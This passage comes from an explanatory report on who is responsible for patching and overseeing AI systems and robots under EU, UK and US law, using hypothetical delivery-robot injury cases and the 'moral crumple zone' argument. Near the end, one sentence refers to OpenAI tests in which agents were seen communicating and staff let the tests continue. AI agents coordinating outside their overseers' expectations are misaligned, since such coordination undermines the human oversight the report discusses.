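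The amendment also moved machinery, which probably includes small delivery robots, into a group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Cars were already in this group. The Commission must instead add requirements to machinery law that reflect the provider's duties on oversight, security and monitoring, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements do not have to reflect Article 26, so a company that runs delivery robots may have no specific duty under EU AI law to oversee them or suspend their use.

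### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, including robot vacuum cleaners and the servers they depend on. It excludes medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own rules. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" throughout a product's support period and normally provide the security updates for free. They must release these updates separately from new features where technically feasible.

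The support period must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Makers must also take the product's expected lifetime into account, so five years may be too short for a robot that normally lasts eight. They must tell buyers when support will end.

Where appropriate, products must install security updates automatically by default and let the user opt out or postpone them. The Act's recitals make an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The security cases suggested a similar division between home robots and factory robots. A delivery fleet falls in between, since a business runs it but its robots travel among the public.

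Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting duties also cover products sold before the Act, but the duty to patch covers those products only if somebody substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. Owners of today's Unitree robots therefore gain little from the patching duty. For new products, the maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which gives manufacturers that ignore researchers' emails a strong reason to answer them.

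Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act. The maker therefore doesn't need a second security assessment, but meeting the security requirements doesn't establish that the system is accurate or that people can oversee it.

### Paying for the harm

Both Acts regulate what companies must do, while the new Product Liability Directive determines when a manufacturer must pay compensation. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

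Under the older rules, a maker could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update or from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety", as long as the cause was within the maker's control. Control includes the ability to send updates, so a maker that can still update its robots after selling them remains liable for such defects.

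The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot use the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. National laws may also differ on whether a maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

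### A patch that the operator ignored

Suppose a courier company in an EU country buys a fleet of delivery robots in late 2028 and switches off automatic updates. In January 2029 the maker learns of a weakness that would let an outsider disable the robots' obstacle detection. It issues a patch within a week and tells the company to install it at once, but the company doesn't. Six weeks later an attacker exploits the weakness, and a robot hits a pedestrian, breaking her leg.

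Her simplest claim is probably against the courier company for negligence under national law, because the company knew about a dangerous weakness, had a free repair available and still kept the robots on the pavement. Negligence rules vary by country, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made such claims against AI users more uniform. She also could not rely on a breach of Article 26 if the robot counts as machinery.

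She might sue the maker too, particularly if the courier company had no money. The directive's recitals state that the maker should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. But the pedestrian could base her claim on the original weakness, which was in the robot when it was sold. Even if someone else's act or omission also contributed to the injury, the directive does not allow the maker to pay her less. If the maker lost, it could try to recover some of the money from the courier company.

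No court has yet decided whether an available patch cures the original defect for this purpose. The pedestrian's argument seems strongest if the weakness was basic, such as using the same secret key in every robot, because the public is entitled to expect better. It seems weaker if the fault was obscure and the maker found and fixed it quickly, since no complex software is free of faults.

The maker's responsibility is also uncertain because the company had switched off automatic updates. The maker could argue that it therefore had no control over installation. She could answer that a safer robot would not have left the depot without the patch. But a robot that stopped working until every minor update was installed would be impractical, so much would depend on how clearly the maker had marked this patch as urgent.

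### The same injury with no patch

Suppose the maker learned of the weakness in January but never issued a patch. The pedestrian then has a much stronger claim against the maker. It could have sent an update that was necessary for safety and did not, so it cannot defend itself by pointing to the robot's condition at sale. It also broke its duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to deal with vulnerabilities without delay. If the pedestrian shows that this safety requirement was meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered, the court must presume the robot was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

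The courier company's liability depends on what it knew. No patch existed for it to install, and if nobody had told it about the weakness, a negligence claim would be difficult. If researchers had published the weakness and the company had kept the fleet running, the claimant could argue that it should have withdrawn the robots.

The answer is less certain if the attack comes on the day the maker discovers the weakness, before there is time to write a patch. The pedestrian could still argue that the original weakness was a defect, but a claim based on the missing update would be weak.

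Another uncertain case is a robot still in use after its support ends. A maker that stopped sending patches after five years would have met its duty under the Cyber Resilience Act if five years was an adequate support period, even if the robot injured someone in the seventh. But the maker can usually be liable for ten years after sale, and the directive's recitals leave open how much protection the public can expect from an old machine. According to the recitals, the directive does not itself oblige anyone to provide updates, but its text makes the maker liable for a lack of necessary ones. A court will have to decide how these provisions apply together.

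### Two companies behind one British vehicle

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for the driving from responsibility for the journey. Each vehicle permitted to drive itself has an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must make sure it continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

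For a journey with no responsible person aboard, a separately licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems, such as a car stopping in a junction. If someone aboard must be ready to take over, the Act protects that person from prosecution for how the vehicle drove while it was driving itself, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

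Waymo could hold both roles in Britain. If one company made the cars and another ran the service, they could disagree about who was responsible for an incident like the one in Austin. The developer could blame the operator's worker for giving the wrong answer, and the operator could blame the developer's software for sending an ambiguous question and acting on the reply. The Act gives each company a role but does not settle every case in which both failures contribute, and much will depend on the detailed regulations.

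An older British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, is clearer about who pays when someone misses a patch. The insurer of an automated vehicle normally compensates an injured third party first. It can then recover money from a policyholder who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue about who neglected the software. The EU could adopt a similar arrangement for delivery robots, but it would have to require insurance for them.

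### A voluntary code for updates

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) assigns tasks to developers, system operators and data custodians. Data custodians are the people or organisations that control access to data and look after its integrity. One organisation may have several of these roles. For example, a hospital that runs a sepsis alert on its own patient records would be both a system operator and a data custodian.

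The code is more specific about updates than the AI Act. Developers are to provide security patches where possible, notify operators and have a contingency plan for weaknesses they cannot patch. Operators are to deliver the patches to users and tell users before updating a model. Developers should test a major update as if it were a new model, and give operators early access or a choice of versions so they can prepare.

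It also recommends that developers keep a log of changes to system prompts, like the one a ChatGPT user asked for after the GPT-4o rollback. The developer can decide whether customers see the log.

In the first version of the delivery-robot case, the maker would have followed the code and the courier company would not have. But nobody could fine the courier company for that, because the code is voluntary, including the parts labelled requirements. In a dispute, the code would mainly serve as evidence of what a reasonable company does. Buyers can give it more force by writing it into their contracts.

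### Contracts and gaps in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that divides the upkeep of AI systems between developer and operator. Rules for specific sectors assign some of these duties, such as the recall rules that apply to Waymo. The federal government also has influence as a customer. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, directs agencies to seek contracts that let them monitor and evaluate an AI system throughout its use. Under the memorandum, agencies should also require vendors to notify them before adding new AI features.

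These terms help only the agency that signs the contract. A member of the public injured by an agency's robot could not normally enforce them. The memorandum also does not cover national security systems.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the gap this leaves in military purchasing. They traced a hypothetical AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. The official guidance supported general cybersecurity well but gave little or no direction on what should trigger retraining or how to manage drift. Some supplementary documents provided part of that direction. An officer who follows only the main process could therefore sign a contract that doesn't specify who must retrain the model, a question Cruickshank and Kohtz wanted buyers to settle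 at the start.

There were also no federal standards for the remote assistance of driverless cars when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its findings in spring 2026. No rule set the longest acceptable delay, so the companies in effect chose their own. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds in one direction. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the worker and 80 on the way back, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figure. Without a standard, a worker, a company or a court has no agreed measure to check these delays against, though this does not show that any of the delays is unsafe.

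### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish raises an objection to laws that require human oversight. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

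A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 supports the objection. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber. The NTSB said the driver had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers and to guard against the inattention that Bainbridge had warned of decades earlier.

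Naming an overseer in every organisation could make this worse. A company might give a junior employee the title, a dashboard and a stop button, and then blame that employee after an accident.

A reasonable reply is that the law can assign each duty to whoever has the power to carry it out. The AI Act already does this to some extent. Article 26 places its duties on the organisation rather than the individual overseer, and an organisation breaks the law if it assigns oversight to someone without authority or support. The provider must supply a way to stop the system. A company has to patch code or withdraw a robot only if it is able to.

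By this standard, the on-call staff at OpenAI who let the tests continue in June 2026 bear some responsibility, because they had seen agents communicating and could have recommended a pause. The remote worker in Austin bears less, because the worker could answer "No" or "Yes" but could not reword the prompt, change the target for handling time or make the car send the question to a second person. Waymo made those decisions. Michigan's nurses could ignore a sepsis alert but could not recalibrate the model, so it would make little sense to hold them responsible for its accuracy.

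The reply is weaker when the overseer can't use the power in practice. An overseer may have only two seconds to press a stop button, or may know that they will lose their job if they stop the system too often. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still unclear when oversight counts as effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and that testing for this will be complex. Inspectors could start with exercises in which a company introduces a fault without warning and records whether the overseer notices and can stop the system in time. If most trained people fail, the problem is how the company designed the job.

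Assigning duties to whoever has the power to prevent harm also gives companies a reason to avoid having that power. A maker could sell a robot that it cannot update, or give the operator a control that the operator is unlikely to use well. The Cyber Resilience Act partly prevents this by requiring makers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates. Regulators should apply the same principle to oversight by asking who could reasonably have kept the power to prevent the harm, as well as who held it when the harm occurred.
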